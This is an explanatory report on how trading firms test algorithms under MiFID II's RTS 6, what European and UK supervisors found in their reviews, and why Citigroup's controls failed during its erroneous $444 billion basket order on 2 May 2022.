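Some faults need a rare coincidence, such as a cancellation that reaches the exchange in the same instant as a trading halt. Suppose that one of these appears at random, on average once in 10,000 hours of trading. A firm simulates 2,000 hours, which is nearly a year of trading days. The expected number of appearances during the test is 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2. The chance of seeing none at all is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, so the chance that the test reveals the fault is:

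1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18, or 18%

To raise that chance to 95%, the firm would need about 30,000 hours, because 1 − e^(−3) is about 0.95.

By the same formula, a fault that appeared on average every 667 hours, or roughly every 78 trading days, would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 2,000 hours of testing. A clean result therefore lets a firm rule out only more frequent faults with 95% confidence.

A fault that appears once in 10,000 trading hours affects a single algorithm less than once every four and a half years on average. But if a bank runs 50 algorithms and each has its own fault of this kind, one of them will go wrong about once a month.

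Faster computers help less than one might expect. A firm might simulate 30,000 hours over a weekend, but if it has only one year of recordings, it will replay the same year 15 times. A coincidence that did not occur in that year will not occur in the test. Testers do much better when they can guess what would trigger a failure, because they can build it into a scenario and run it on the first morning.

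TraderServe suggested a minimum list of such scenarios to ESMA, including delays in data and trading connections, a sudden loss of buyers or sellers, typing errors by other traders, several kinds of manipulative algorithm, and the effect of switching off the tested algorithm. The company advised against an exhaustive list because an algorithm's designer should know its weak points best and might stop looking for them after testing the official scenarios.

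It is hard to know how often these faults occur. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, software suppliers, exchanges and clearing houses. IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms 'more common than anticipated,' says Chicago Fed study* (2012) reported that high-speed firms often skipped recommended checks to avoid slowing their trading. By contrast, *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* quotes people who could not recall any incident caused by a failure of pre-launch controls. Memory is a poor guide to frequency, because an event that happens to one algorithm every four or five years may never have happened to anyone in a group of 19.

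### What firms told ESMA in 2021

ESMA asked the industry about test environments in a consultation that closed in March 2021, and published the answers that September in its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021). The respondents were mostly regulated firms, which have an interest in cheap and flexible rules, so their complaints about cost and prescriptive requirements are somewhat less credible. Their complaints that the tests were unrealistic are easier to believe, since these might have led ESMA to demand more of the firms.

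Some respondents had no problem with the exchanges' test environments, but most wanted at least some improvement. Some said that these environments were suitable only for checking conformance and connections, testing simple algorithms and running some stress tests, and would rarely be good enough for a robust test of disorderly trading. Many firms therefore ran their behavioural tests in their own environments. One exchange's test system cannot simulate all the exchanges and other data sources that an algorithm trading on several exchanges uses.

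A large group said test environments did not represent real trading conditions. They asked for the same message capacity as the live system, better data, enough orders to trade against, real share symbols in place of dummy ones, and simulations of particular turbulent days. Without other orders to trade against, a tester can confirm that an algorithm's order arrived but learn very little about how the algorithm would affect a market.

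Respondents also told ESMA that criteria and procedures differed between exchanges, so the same software could get different results. Other respondents wanted a dedicated team to do the testing. A programmer who misunderstands a requirement will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the faulty program will pass.

The most damaging comment concerned certification, the test that software must pass before an exchange lets it connect. Firms sometimes had to build a special version of their software for this test, which, as the respondent pointed out, defeats its purpose. The exchange then certifies a program that will never trade, and does not examine how the version that will trade differs from it. ESMA gave no figure for how often this happened.

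The trade associations were more satisfied. FIA EPTA considered the exchanges' test environments fit for purpose, although it saw room for improvement at some of them. FESE (2021), the federation of European exchanges, whose members run these environments, wrote that testing requirements and other safeguards had "proved their efficiency".

ESMA concluded that firms had a good experience overall, but it accepted that most wanted better test environments. It promised to consider their suggestions in a future review of the technical rules. It refused to relax the separation between test and live systems because it saw risks in experimenting with new strategies near the live market. It also dropped its plan to define "disorderly trading conditions", which had attracted little support.

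ESMA proposed that RTS 6 should name the outcomes that behavioural tests must ensure, such as no contribution to excess volatility, and let each firm choose its method. Supervisors could then at least compare what firms had tested for. But a firm that used replay could honestly but wrongly report that its algorithm did not add to volatility, as the firm in the table above would.

### How firms test in practice

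The fullest evidence on firms' practices comes from *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022). Between 2017 and 2020, the two sociologists and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly with firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. They found that firms routinely tested strategies on historical data and increased the size of their trading only gradually. They also warned that a firm could formally comply with MiFID II without making markets much more stable, because the directive leaves so much to the firm's own judgement.

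Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff, went much further. Its trading strategies come from a machine-learning system. In 2018 it hired a US law firm to run an exercise in which several failures combined to make the system build up huge positions and set off a market panic while its monitoring was faulty. Lawyers then questioned the staff as a regulator would. To create the scenario, the engineers had to switch off some controls that would normally have prevented it.

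The lawyers judged the firm's protections extremely strong, but the firm still tightened some monitoring procedures afterwards. The exercise could reveal how people and software cope when several safeguards fail together, which an ordinary simulation cannot. Min and Borch thought that Tyler had probably done more than most of its competitors. By contrast, an interviewee in the UK study described a firm that hired consultants about a month before the rules took effect and asked them to do the minimum.

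Machine learning makes it harder to choose the right test scenarios, because a tester who does not know which pattern in the data a system relies on cannot easily construct a scenario in which that pattern breaks down. In a study based on 213 interviews, Borch found that people who use certain machine-learning trading systems have little insight into how and why the systems arrive at their trading rules, which matters particularly when markets change dramatically. His book *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes systems that are opaque even to their designers.

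### When every system works as designed

Min and Borch also describe a failure that no firm could have found by testing its own software. On 6 May 2010, technical problems at the New York Stock Exchange delayed its data. The feed that trading firms bought directly from the exchange ran about 0.008 seconds late on average, while the public feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several shares. Many firms' systems compared the two feeds, detected the mismatch and stopped trading, as designed. The market lost those traders when it was already short of buyers, and prices fell further.

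US regulators concluded that these pauses were not a dominant cause of the crash, though later researchers have disputed that. Either way, a simulation at any one firm would have shown a safeguard working as intended. A tester could have found the danger only by running many firms' algorithms together in one simulated market, and trading firms do not share their code with competitors.

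## What did supervisors find when they checked?

Supervisors can look inside competing trading firms, which the firms cannot do to each other. In the reviews they published between 2018 and 2025, supervisors read documents and questioned staff, but none reported running a firm's algorithms. Most firms had automatic limits on orders, and the launches supervisors examined were usually cautious. Simulation testing was weaker, and many firms could not explain in writing what they had tested or why it was enough.

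A thematic review is a supervisor's examination of one subject across several firms. The supervisor chooses the firms and usually doesn't publish their names or how many there were. Only the FCA's 2025 review gave a sample size, so "most firms" in the other reviews could mean 6 out of 10 or 60 out of 70.

### Before the rules applied

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) examined automated trading between the summer of 2014 and May 2015, applying guidelines that ESMA had written before RTS 6 existed. According to the AFM's *Trading in control* (2015), some firms thought the guidelines did not cover them because they did not trade at high speed. Some relied entirely on the exchange, or on the firm that cleared their trades, to control their orders. Others had developed controls through experience, but only a few employees knew how the controls worked.

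The AFM pointed out that such a firm is vulnerable if those employees leave. It told firms to document their controls and argued that doing so could reveal shortcomings. For example, a programmer who has to list the maximum order size for each algorithm may discover that one has no limit. This is a good argument for the documentation that RTS 6 later required.

The FCA published *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* in February 2018, a month after RTS 6 took effect, but its examples come from before then. The report combines several reviews of banks, investment managers and firms that trade with their own money. In one then-recent review, FCA staff followed the whole process from development to launch and interviewed traders, researchers, programmers, risk and compliance staff, and senior managers. The FCA gave each firm detailed feedback and, where necessary, a list of actions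 to take.

Some firms had no suitable way to identify all their algorithmic trading. A basic search would find the programs on well-established desks but often miss those on desks that used algorithms only occasionally. This matters because a firm will not test a program it has not recognised as an algorithm. Firms also had difficulty showing what counted as a material change, which triggers new testing. At some firms, different desks tested in different ways, or a few people approved new algorithms with nobody independent among them.

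Every firm in these reviews had the main types of pre-trade control that RTS 6 lists, but the FCA saw large differences in quality. The table gives the FCA's examples.

| Control | Basic version | Enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Order volume and value | One limit per client or strategy, whatever it trades | A limit that moves with the share's average daily volume and the quantity available at the best price |
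| Messages | One limit for the whole trading day | Limits for shorter periods, such as 15 minutes, or for each share |
| Repeated orders | A count of repeated orders during the day | A count of both repeated and rejected orders |
| Price collar | A comparison between the order's price and the current market price | Different collars for orders that wait in the book and orders that trade at once, or an estimate of the order's effect on the price |
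| Market and credit risk | One overall limit for the day | Separate limits for parts of the firm's trading over a set period, or for each share |

Suppose a firm caps every order at 100,000 shares. The largest order allowed would be 0.2% of a day's trading in a large company's stock that trades 50 million shares a day, but a whole day's trading in a small company's stock that trades 100,000. A cap of 1% of average daily volume would instead limit orders to 500,000 shares in the large company and 1,000 in the small one.

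Some firms applied a single limit to many clients or strategies and often set it far above normal trading levels. The FCA wrote that it was difficult to show that such controls worked. These firms would have passed a review that checked only whether they had a maximum order value.

Some firms also tested only whether an algorithm ran efficiently, met its performance benchmark and made money, so they could not show how it might affect the market. They usually considered manipulation only after the algorithm had started trading. Some missed cases where several of their strategies, each harmless alone, might together mislead other traders about supply and demand.

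At most of the smaller specialist firms, compliance staff took part in an algorithm's development from first design to launch, but they did not always know enough to ask the right questions. At larger, more complex firms, they were not always fully involved.

### The first self-assessments

From 2018, supervisors could read yearly self-assessments. The AFM's *Algorithmic trading – governance and controls* (2021) describes a two-phase project. Dutch supervisors first analysed parts of the self-assessments of exchanges and of firms that trade with their own money. They then chose a small number of firms and exchanges, read the evidence behind the self-assessments, and held about five interviews at each with specialists in subjects such as testing, software and compliance.

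Most of the trading firms had substantially improved the structure and detail of their self-assessments. All of them went through RTS 6 article by article, though some did not at first explain how they complied. Firms had also hired risk and compliance staff with a background in algorithmic trading. The AFM had no specific complaints about governance this time, and suggested that might be because it had shown heightened interest in the subject a year earlier.

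The interviews uncovered a more serious problem. Firms disagreed about what "disorderly trading" meant, so they tested for it in different ways. Some checked that the exchange processed their messages properly, which is close to a conformance test. Others pointed to their pre-trade controls or to the software that watches for manipulation. These safeguards are useful, but none of them tests how an algorithm reacts when buyers disappear. The AFM told firms to interpret "disorderly trading conditions" explicitly so that they could test for them.

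The exchanges did little to correct this. When members certified their tests, the exchanges accepted explanations of varying quality. The exchanges' own simulators ranged from order books that staff made up on request to artificial markets that generated orders in real time. Not all exchanges checked a new member's controls before admitting it, and some had had problems halting trading automatically.

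In May 2021 the Central Bank of Ireland sent the chief executives of algorithmic trading firms a letter titled *Thematic assessment of Algorithmic Trading Firms’ compliance with RTS 6*. It praised experienced staff, comprehensive controls on development and testing, and regular stress tests. But it found that most firms' self-assessments did not properly cover whether governance was adequate, how and where the firm tested its algorithms, or what part internal audit played.

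Firms could not give the Central Bank of Ireland enough detail about their test environments. The bank therefore lacked the information to be sure that an algorithm would not add to disorder, would keep working in a stressed market, and could be switched off without causing further disorder. It still called the testing controls strong, and did not explain how it could do so without this information. That verdict probably deserves less weight than the bank's criticisms, which rest on the firms' failure to produce documents.

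Many of the difficulties arose because Irish firms relied on algorithms, staff and policies from elsewhere in their international groups, and the Irish boards had little part in setting or questioning the controls. Some firms had no formal plan for what the head of compliance should do after somebody used the kill switch. The supervisors imposed repair programmes with deadlines on firms where they had specific concerns, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank publishes review of firms undertaking algorithmic trading* (2021).

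Two and a half years later the same supervisors reviewed the self-assessment process itself. *Financial Services Regulation and Compliance* (2023), a summary by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, lists significant improvements, all of which addressed criticisms from 2021. Firms had formal processes for developing, testing and monitoring algorithms. The Irish companies had their own policies, and the duties of the staff who run the trading were now clearly separate from those of the staff who check it.

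The self-assessments had improved less. Some still lacked enough detail to show compliance, which the supervisors attributed to poor governance. Records of material changes and procedures for conformance testing were also incomplete. Without complete records, a firm cannot easily prove that it retested the algorithms that needed it.

### ESMA tries to standardise the document

ESMA's 2021 report on algorithmic trading devotes a chapter to self-assessments, but its evidence is a public consultation, not an inspection of firms. In the consultation, ESMA described the problem from the supervisor's side. RTS 6 prescribes no format, so the documents varied greatly in detail and national supervisors found them hard to compare. It proposed four changes:

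- a standard format for the whole EU
- compulsory submission to the national supervisor
- a review every two years instead of every year, with the stress test still annual
- a statement of which test environment the firm had used for which algorithms

A slight majority of respondents opposed the standard format, partly because they saw no evidence that existing self-assessments were insufficient. That argument looked weaker two months after the consultation closed, when the Irish letter reported gaps at most of the firms under review. Their stronger objection was that one format would not suit both a small firm with a few simple algorithms and a large one with hundreds.

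ESMA dropped the standard format. It also dropped the statement about test environments, citing limited support. That omission mattered because Irish firms had been unable to supply this information. ESMA kept its proposals for a review every two years and compulsory submission, and insisted that a self-assessment should be proper due diligence, "not just a statement of compliance".

Five years later, neither surviving proposal was in force in the Netherlands. According to the AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the review was still annual. The AFM would request the validation report from "a number of" investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026. Any other firm would write its report, have its managers approve it and file it, possibly without any supervisor reading it that year.

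### Pre-trade controls across the EU

The next large exercise followed the Citigroup trader's input error of 2 May 2022, after which share prices in the Nordic countries fell sharply within minutes. ESMA and the national authorities then sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of EU firms (ESMA, 2024). In January 2024 they followed up with a common supervisory action, in which national authorities examine these controls in their own countries under ESMA's coordination.

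The authorities asked how firms set their limits and used hard and soft blocks, how these limits related to their credit and risk limits, who monitored them, and what happened when a firm outsourced trading to a country outside the EU. These questions went further than paperwork reviews, which tend to check only whether a control exists.

ESMA announced the result on 2 July 2025 in a short press release, which Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reproduces. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into both their trading and their risk management. But the way they implemented and governed the controls was "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA did not say how many firms the authorities had examined, how results differed between countries or what the weak controls looked like.

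In its February 2026 guidance, written in response to the findings, ESMA said that a limit the trading desk can override is not a hard block, and that limits on child orders alone are not enough. ESMA probably would not have spelled this out if every firm already knew it, but it is not known how common the mistakes were.

The exercise was also slow. The guidance came nearly four years after the Nordic crash. Sampled firms with weak controls may have heard from their national supervisor much sooner, but firms outside the sample had to wait for the guidance.

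### Ten trading firms in 2025

In August 2025 the FCA published its review of ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It chose large, medium and small firms with different approaches to algorithmic trading. It checked whether each firm's self-assessment covered every part of RTS 6, how good the document was, and what evidence supported its conclusions.

The firms did best on the controls closest to the market. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. Most ran the required conformance tests, and some ran many more than the exchange demanded. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly and in phases, often after small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Before moving an algorithm to a new market, many firms reviewed it as if it were new, even if it had run for years elsewhere.

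Firms had also dealt with some of the problems from 2018. Most now kept a complete list of their algorithms and had a clear definition of a material change. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Without this check, such mistakes are hard to notice, because the firm doesn't test the change and so has no result for anyone to question.

The weaknesses were mainly in the work done before an algorithm reaches the market. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions. Others had no formally documented testing policy. Some looked for possible market abuse mainly after trading had begun, a practice the FCA had already criticised in 2018. The best firms tested against historical periods of high stress and quickly added new ones as they occurred.

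Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. RTS 6 leaves the buyer responsible for testing. Most firms in the sample wrote their own algorithms, so the problem may be more common among banks and investment managers that buy theirs.

The self-assessments varied widely in detail. Some did not address parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing or the training of compliance staff. Others described outdated policies, and some firms needed to fix known deficiencies more efficiently. Compliance staff at some firms had too little technical knowledge to challenge the traders, and some of them poorly understood the firm's own pre-trade controls.

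The good result on pre-trade controls needs some caution because the sample was small. Suppose that one in ten principal trading firms had inadequate controls and the FCA had picked its ten at random. The chance that all ten would be sound is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%

If a quarter of all firms had inadequate controls, the chance that ten firms picked at random would all have adequate ones would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The result is therefore good evidence against widespread failure, but it is quite compatible with inadequate controls at one firm in ten. The FCA did not claim to have picked firms at random, so this calculation is only a rough guide, and it does not apply to banks.

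The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback and asked some for attestations, which are formal statements confirming to the supervisor that a firm has taken, or will take, a particular step. The published review did not give the number of firms that had to provide one. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its September response to a freedom-of-information request, put the number at two and added that the FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review.

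The FCA sought attestations from two of the ten firms, which suggests it thought ordinary feedback was enough for most of them. It did not say in its answer whether the two firms had poor tests, poor documents or too few qualified staff. The lack of new data requests is weaker evidence, because the FCA replied only weeks after it published the review. An attestation is a mild remedy for a weak self-assessment, because the supervisor again relies on the firm's word unless it goes back to check.

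### Were firms just ticking boxes?

Critics often call compliance rules box-ticking. For RTS 6, this would mean that firms produce the required tests and documents, but these have no effect on which algorithms they launch, what limits they set or how they monitor them. If so, supervisors would expect to find self-assessments that assert compliance without evidence, tests that a dangerous algorithm would pass, approvers who lack the knowledge to refuse, and the same faults year after year.

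The reviews describe many thin self-assessments, but the firms were often doing more than they had written down. Irish supervisors saw extensive controls on orders that firms' policies did not formally reflect. In 2025 the FCA found firms that ran simulations without documented procedures for them. Firms that treated the rules as a paperwork exercise would be more likely to have tidy files and neglected controls, and firms that left out parts of RTS 6 altogether had not completed the paperwork either.

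The reviewers' methods make this less reassuring. A supervisor who starts with the self-assessment will easily notice a missing chapter. A complete, well-written chapter about a weak test is much harder to catch, because the supervisor has to understand the test. The findings may therefore over-represent firms that had good controls but documented them poorly, and miss firms that documented weak tests well.

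The criticism is most convincing for tests of disorderly trading. When the AFM went beyond firms' self-assessments to interviews and supporting evidence, it found that some had used checks designed for something else to meet this duty. More than four years later, weak simulations were still a problem among the FCA's ten firms. Such tests produce a signed record, but a dangerous algorithm can still pass them. RTS 6 makes this easy because it sets no pass mark for behavioural tests.

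The evidence is mixed on whether the people in charge were able to reject an algorithm. Dutch supervisors judged risk and compliance staff sufficiently knowledgeable in 2021. British supervisors found in both 2018 and 2025 that knowledge varied between firms. Some firms had compliance staff who questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave, so the rule can work as intended. But it requires only a general understanding, which a person can have without being able to tell a good simulation from a bad one.

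The paperwork may also have helped. The FCA reported in 2025 that self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review and that most firms understood the requirements better. Some firms had external auditors review their self-assessments, and the auditors often recommended fixes that the firms then tracked to completion. In Ireland, the 2021 review led to programmes to fix faults, and the 2023 review found that firms had corrected several of them.

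The British comparison is weaker than the Irish one. The 2018 report covered banks and investment managers as well as specialist trading firms, whereas all ten firms in the 2025 sample were specialists. The 2018 report also did not describe the quality of self-assessments, so an outsider cannot check the claim that they improved. In Ireland, the same supervisors looked twice and could see whether firms had fixed the faults identified the first time.

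The Irish improvements and the Dutch progress on governance both came after supervisors had read the documents and complained. This suggests that a self-assessment does more good when the firm expects an informed reader, though firms may have been improving anyway as they gained experience with rules that were new in 2018. The external auditors offer some support for the first explanation, since they are also informed readers.

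Some of the paperwork duplicated other requirements. In 2026 the AFM allowed firms to leave business continuity and IT security out of their RTS 6 self-assessments, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on financial firms' IT risks, already covered both. It also stopped expecting interim notifications about algorithmic trading, so firms need to notify it only when they start or stop. The AFM kept the parts on algorithms and trading controls, and named retesting changed algorithms as one of its priorities.

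No supervisor has published how many algorithms firms rejected or repaired because of a test, a figure that would help to settle the argument. Suppose two firms each test 200 new algorithms in a year, and one sends 12 back for repair while the other approves all 200. The second firm may have better programmers or easier tests, and a supervisor who saw the figures would know to ask which. ESMA now expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls are triggered, but it does not ask them in its guidance to count failed tests.

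## Why did the controls at Citigroup fail on 2 May 2022?

Enforcement cases are far more detailed than supervisors' reviews, which described firms' controls in general terms without naming the firms. In May 2024 the FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup's London trading company over an order that a trader had entered by mistake on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fuller account of that morning. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the previous four years, when the PRA and the bank's own auditors repeatedly criticised its trading controls.

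### A number in the wrong field

Monday 2 May 2022 was a public holiday in the UK, but most European exchanges were open. Citigroup had received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, an index of shares in many countries. The deal would expose the bank to a fall in share prices, so a trader on its Delta One desk set out to sell shares as a hedge. The trader meant to start with $58 million of European shares.

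A spreadsheet tool that the desk used to work out such baskets was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader therefore entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system, and picked a ready-made index of European shares outside the UK. PTE had one field for the value of the basket in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket was worth:

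58 million × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The regulators' own total, for orders in 349 companies, is $444 billion, or more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

The trader did check the size, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price. The field displayed −58,000,000, and the trader, who was expecting 58 million, clicked to continue. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. The default price made the wrong total look plausible, whereas an empty field or an error message would probably have made the trader look again.

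### One box with 711 warnings

At 08:56, PTE displayed a box containing 711 warnings. Only 18 fitted on the screen, and the rest filled another 39 screenfuls. Of the warnings, 65 were for hard blocks and the others for soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down.

The most important warning was at the bottom of the list. PTE had a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, and this order triggered it. Because a market data feed had failed, the message showed no amount, only a notice that the total value could not be found. The same failure had also undermined the trader's own check.

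The bank already had a hint that traders did not take this box seriously. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed it and sent a basket of orders that traded far too slowly because a software release had applied the wrong price limits. The trader explained that the box appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

After the override, PTE displayed a second box for final confirmation. According to the FCA, it listed 291 remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". That confirmation is the best evidence for the bank's description of the incident, in a 2024 statement to Banking Dive, as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". But people who routinely dismiss warnings will sometimes dismiss an accurate one, so firms need limits that traders cannot override.

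### What the hard blocks stopped

The table uses the FCA's figures to follow the basket from PTE to CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system, and on to the exchanges.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by CitiSmart's algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
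| Suspended by CitiSmart after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold on exchanges | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The regulators count the blocked orders differently. In its summary of the case, the FCA says that controls blocked $255 billion and $189 billion went to the algorithm, while the PRA says that $196 billion of orders reached CitiSmart. The difference is the seven orders that CitiSmart refused because of missing data or closed markets, which the FCA counts as blocked.

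PTE had two hard blocks, which stopped any order for a single company's shares above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion ($444 billion ÷ 349), so most orders passed. The $2 billion limit on each order was more than 30 times the value of the entire basket the trader had meant to sell.

Citigroup checked each parent order, but no firm limit applied to the combined size of all 349. Limits on individual child orders have the same weakness, because they don't cap the combined size of the child orders.

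Since May 2013, a hard block on Citigroup's New York desk had cancelled any basket above a set total value, which was $4 billion in 2022. The bank never installed this block in the European version of PTE. The erroneous basket was 111 times the New York limit, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident entirely.

The bank did not apply a second hard block to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. When traders sent orders straight to an exchange, PTE rejected any order above 95% of the average daily trading in that company's shares. The FCA found that this limit would have cancelled every order in the basket, so the trader had tried to sell roughly a normal day's volume or more in every company on the list.

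### Fourteen minutes of selling

The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm, which started at 08:56:40. The FCA found that it "performed as CGML expected" (CGML is Citigroup's London company). It also limited the damage, because it was spreading the order over the whole day. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted.

A conformance test would not have revealed a fault in this algorithm, because its messages were correct. An ordinary simulation would have shown it following its schedule. A good tester might still have asked why a program meant to blend into the day's trading would accept an order as large as a whole day's trading, but that question is more about order limits than the algorithm's logic.

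CitiSmart's own controls suspended 242 orders after they had begun to trade, some of them because the algorithm was sending messages too quickly. Another control suspended an order if the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. It stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The bank had set the threshold for this control at 5% in 2015. In March 2020 the Electronic Execution desk, which handles clients' electronic orders, raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the crash. The PRA believed that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

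The wider threshold made sense in March 2020, when ordinary price swings would have suspended legitimate orders under the old one, but it stayed in place after markets calmed. If the desk had given the change an expiry date, somebody would have had to justify keeping it.

People could still have stopped the sale. In the six seconds from 08:56:40, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched the alerts was on scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 08:48, the team had handed the monitoring to the Electronic Execution desk, where nobody escalated the alerts. As prices fell, the desk's staff answered clients' questions, telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although the alerts on the bank's monitoring system linked the orders to a single desk and trader.

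Citigroup also had a separate risk team, created in 2018 to meet the new requirement for independent real-time monitoring. But the team received alerts through a different system, which filtered out 226 of the 234 about suspended orders. It first emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, 35 minutes after the order and 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it. The desk did not reply, and the team followed up four hours later.

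The trader found the mistake by chance. At 09:07 they opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the screen showed a rapidly growing $800 million position that would gain if shares fell. The trader went back to PTE and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. Neither regulator mentions anyone using the kill switch that RTS 6 requires.

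### The fall in share prices

The MSCI index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale. Sweden's main index dropped as much as 8%, and the selling briefly wiped €300 billion off European shares, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. The UK holiday had left European markets with about a quarter less liquidity than usual, so each sale moved prices further. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Stockholm fines Citigroup SEK 6M over index price drop* reports falls of about 6.5% in Denmark and about 7% in Finland, lasting around seven minutes.

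The market did not learn the cause immediately. Fortune (2022) cited a Reuters report that blamed an erroneous calculation of a Nasdaq index of Swedish companies. Late that day, Citigroup admitted that its trader had made an error.

The FCA and the PRA wrote only that the price falls coincided with the sales, while Germany's BaFin stated that the orders caused a market disruption. The timing makes BaFin's claim hard to doubt, though other traders' programs probably deepened the fall. John Plassard, a director at the Swiss firm Mirabaud, blamed "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". A stop is an instruction to sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. Tests on replayed market data leave out such reactions from other traders' programs.

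Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel any of the trades. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### What the bank already knew

By May 2022 the PRA had been criticising Citigroup's controls for four years, and the bank had investigated several smaller incidents. In one of them, in May 2018, staff tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at one day's closing price, which should have had no net effect on the market. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split up the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert about the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. The purchase pushed up the price and the bank lost $2.7 million.

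The monitoring system had listed its alerts without ranking them by size. The bank recognised that it should rank them, required traders to get a senior person's approval before sending orders without a price limit, and told the PRA that it would finish the remaining repairs by early 2019.

Citigroup's internal auditors kept finding problems. In August 2020 they examined other trading desks, including one that also used PTE, and reported that nobody in the European business monitored whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. They warned that erroneous orders could "potentially cause market disruption", as happened 21 months later.

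In November 2020 the auditors tested 31 controls on the Delta One desk, 28 of them manual, and judged only 61% effective. An audit in June 2018 had judged 79% effective, but it covered a different set of 19 controls, so the two figures do not prove a decline.

In another report that month, on the Electronic Execution desk, the auditors found that staff had left out some of the algorithm tests required in 2019. They also judged the monitoring of alerts on breached limits to be well designed and effective. Eighteen months later, this desk failed to escalate the 284 alerts. It was covering for another team that day and watching unfamiliar orders, so the audit may have been right about its normal work. The auditors had not tested what would happen when the usual team was away.

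In September 2021 the auditors found that the bank's testing teams could not demonstrate that they had adequately tested trading controls in the yearly exercise, or strategies and applications after material changes. Both kinds of testing are central duties under RTS 6, which had taken effect more than three and a half years earlier. The PRA did not report whether the tests were missing or merely undocumented.

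### The 2021 self-assessment

In August 2020 the PRA wrote to the firms it regulated about weaknesses in trading controls across the industry. It stressed automatic controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades, and demanded a detailed self-assessment by the end of March 2021. Citigroup submitted its assessment on the last day, admitting weaknesses on all 11 of the PRA's points and listing 59 actions to correct them.

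This document was separate from the yearly self-assessments under RTS 6, and neither British regulator reported what Citigroup wrote in those. Still, the 2021 exercise went beyond asserting compliance, and it is good evidence of what a bank will admit when a supervisor asks specific questions and intends to read the answers.

The bank also admitted that between January 2020 and February 2021, its equity derivatives traders changed a mandatory limit about 985 times without the approval that bank policy required. The limit capped the value of trades in CitiQuote, a system that sends clients automatic price quotes. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most were probably harmless, but the traders did not know that they needed approval. Under ESMA's 2026 definition, a limit that a trading desk can change on its own is not a hard block.

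The PRA replied to the self-assessment on 31 January 2022, ten months after receiving it and three months before the crash. Citigroup had not addressed several items in the original letter. In particular, it had not measured how far it relied on manual controls, or used its own past incidents and near misses to decide which to automate first. The PRA had also ordered an outside review of the technology behind the bank's high-frequency trading in November 2021. The bank added the new points to its programme and began sending quarterly updates.

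### A control that nobody knew was off

In January 2021, business staff asked technicians to switch off some checks in XSOR, the router that sends child orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart did the same checks before orders reached the router. A software bug also disabled XSOR's block on duplicate child orders, along with checks on volume and price, which is a fault that a simple test can find.

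For four months, nobody noticed that the control was off. In May, a client's order in a single company set off a loop, and the router, XSOR, sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27. By the time the bank's staff cancelled the parent order at 14:45, XSOR had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The staff who monitored the algorithm had seen nothing, because they relied on notifications from that control.

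The bank corrected the fault within two days. A test after the January change could have caught it before any client was affected. A technician would only have had to send the same order through the altered router repeatedly and check whether the duplicates got through. RTS 6 requires retesting after a substantial update, and switching off risk checks should count as one.

A busy team might also consider this kind of change too small to test. The staff thought they were removing something redundant, but the change was dangerous because of an effect they had not intended. Their opinion of its importance was therefore a poor guide to whether it needed a test.

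### Tests that stopped at each system's edge

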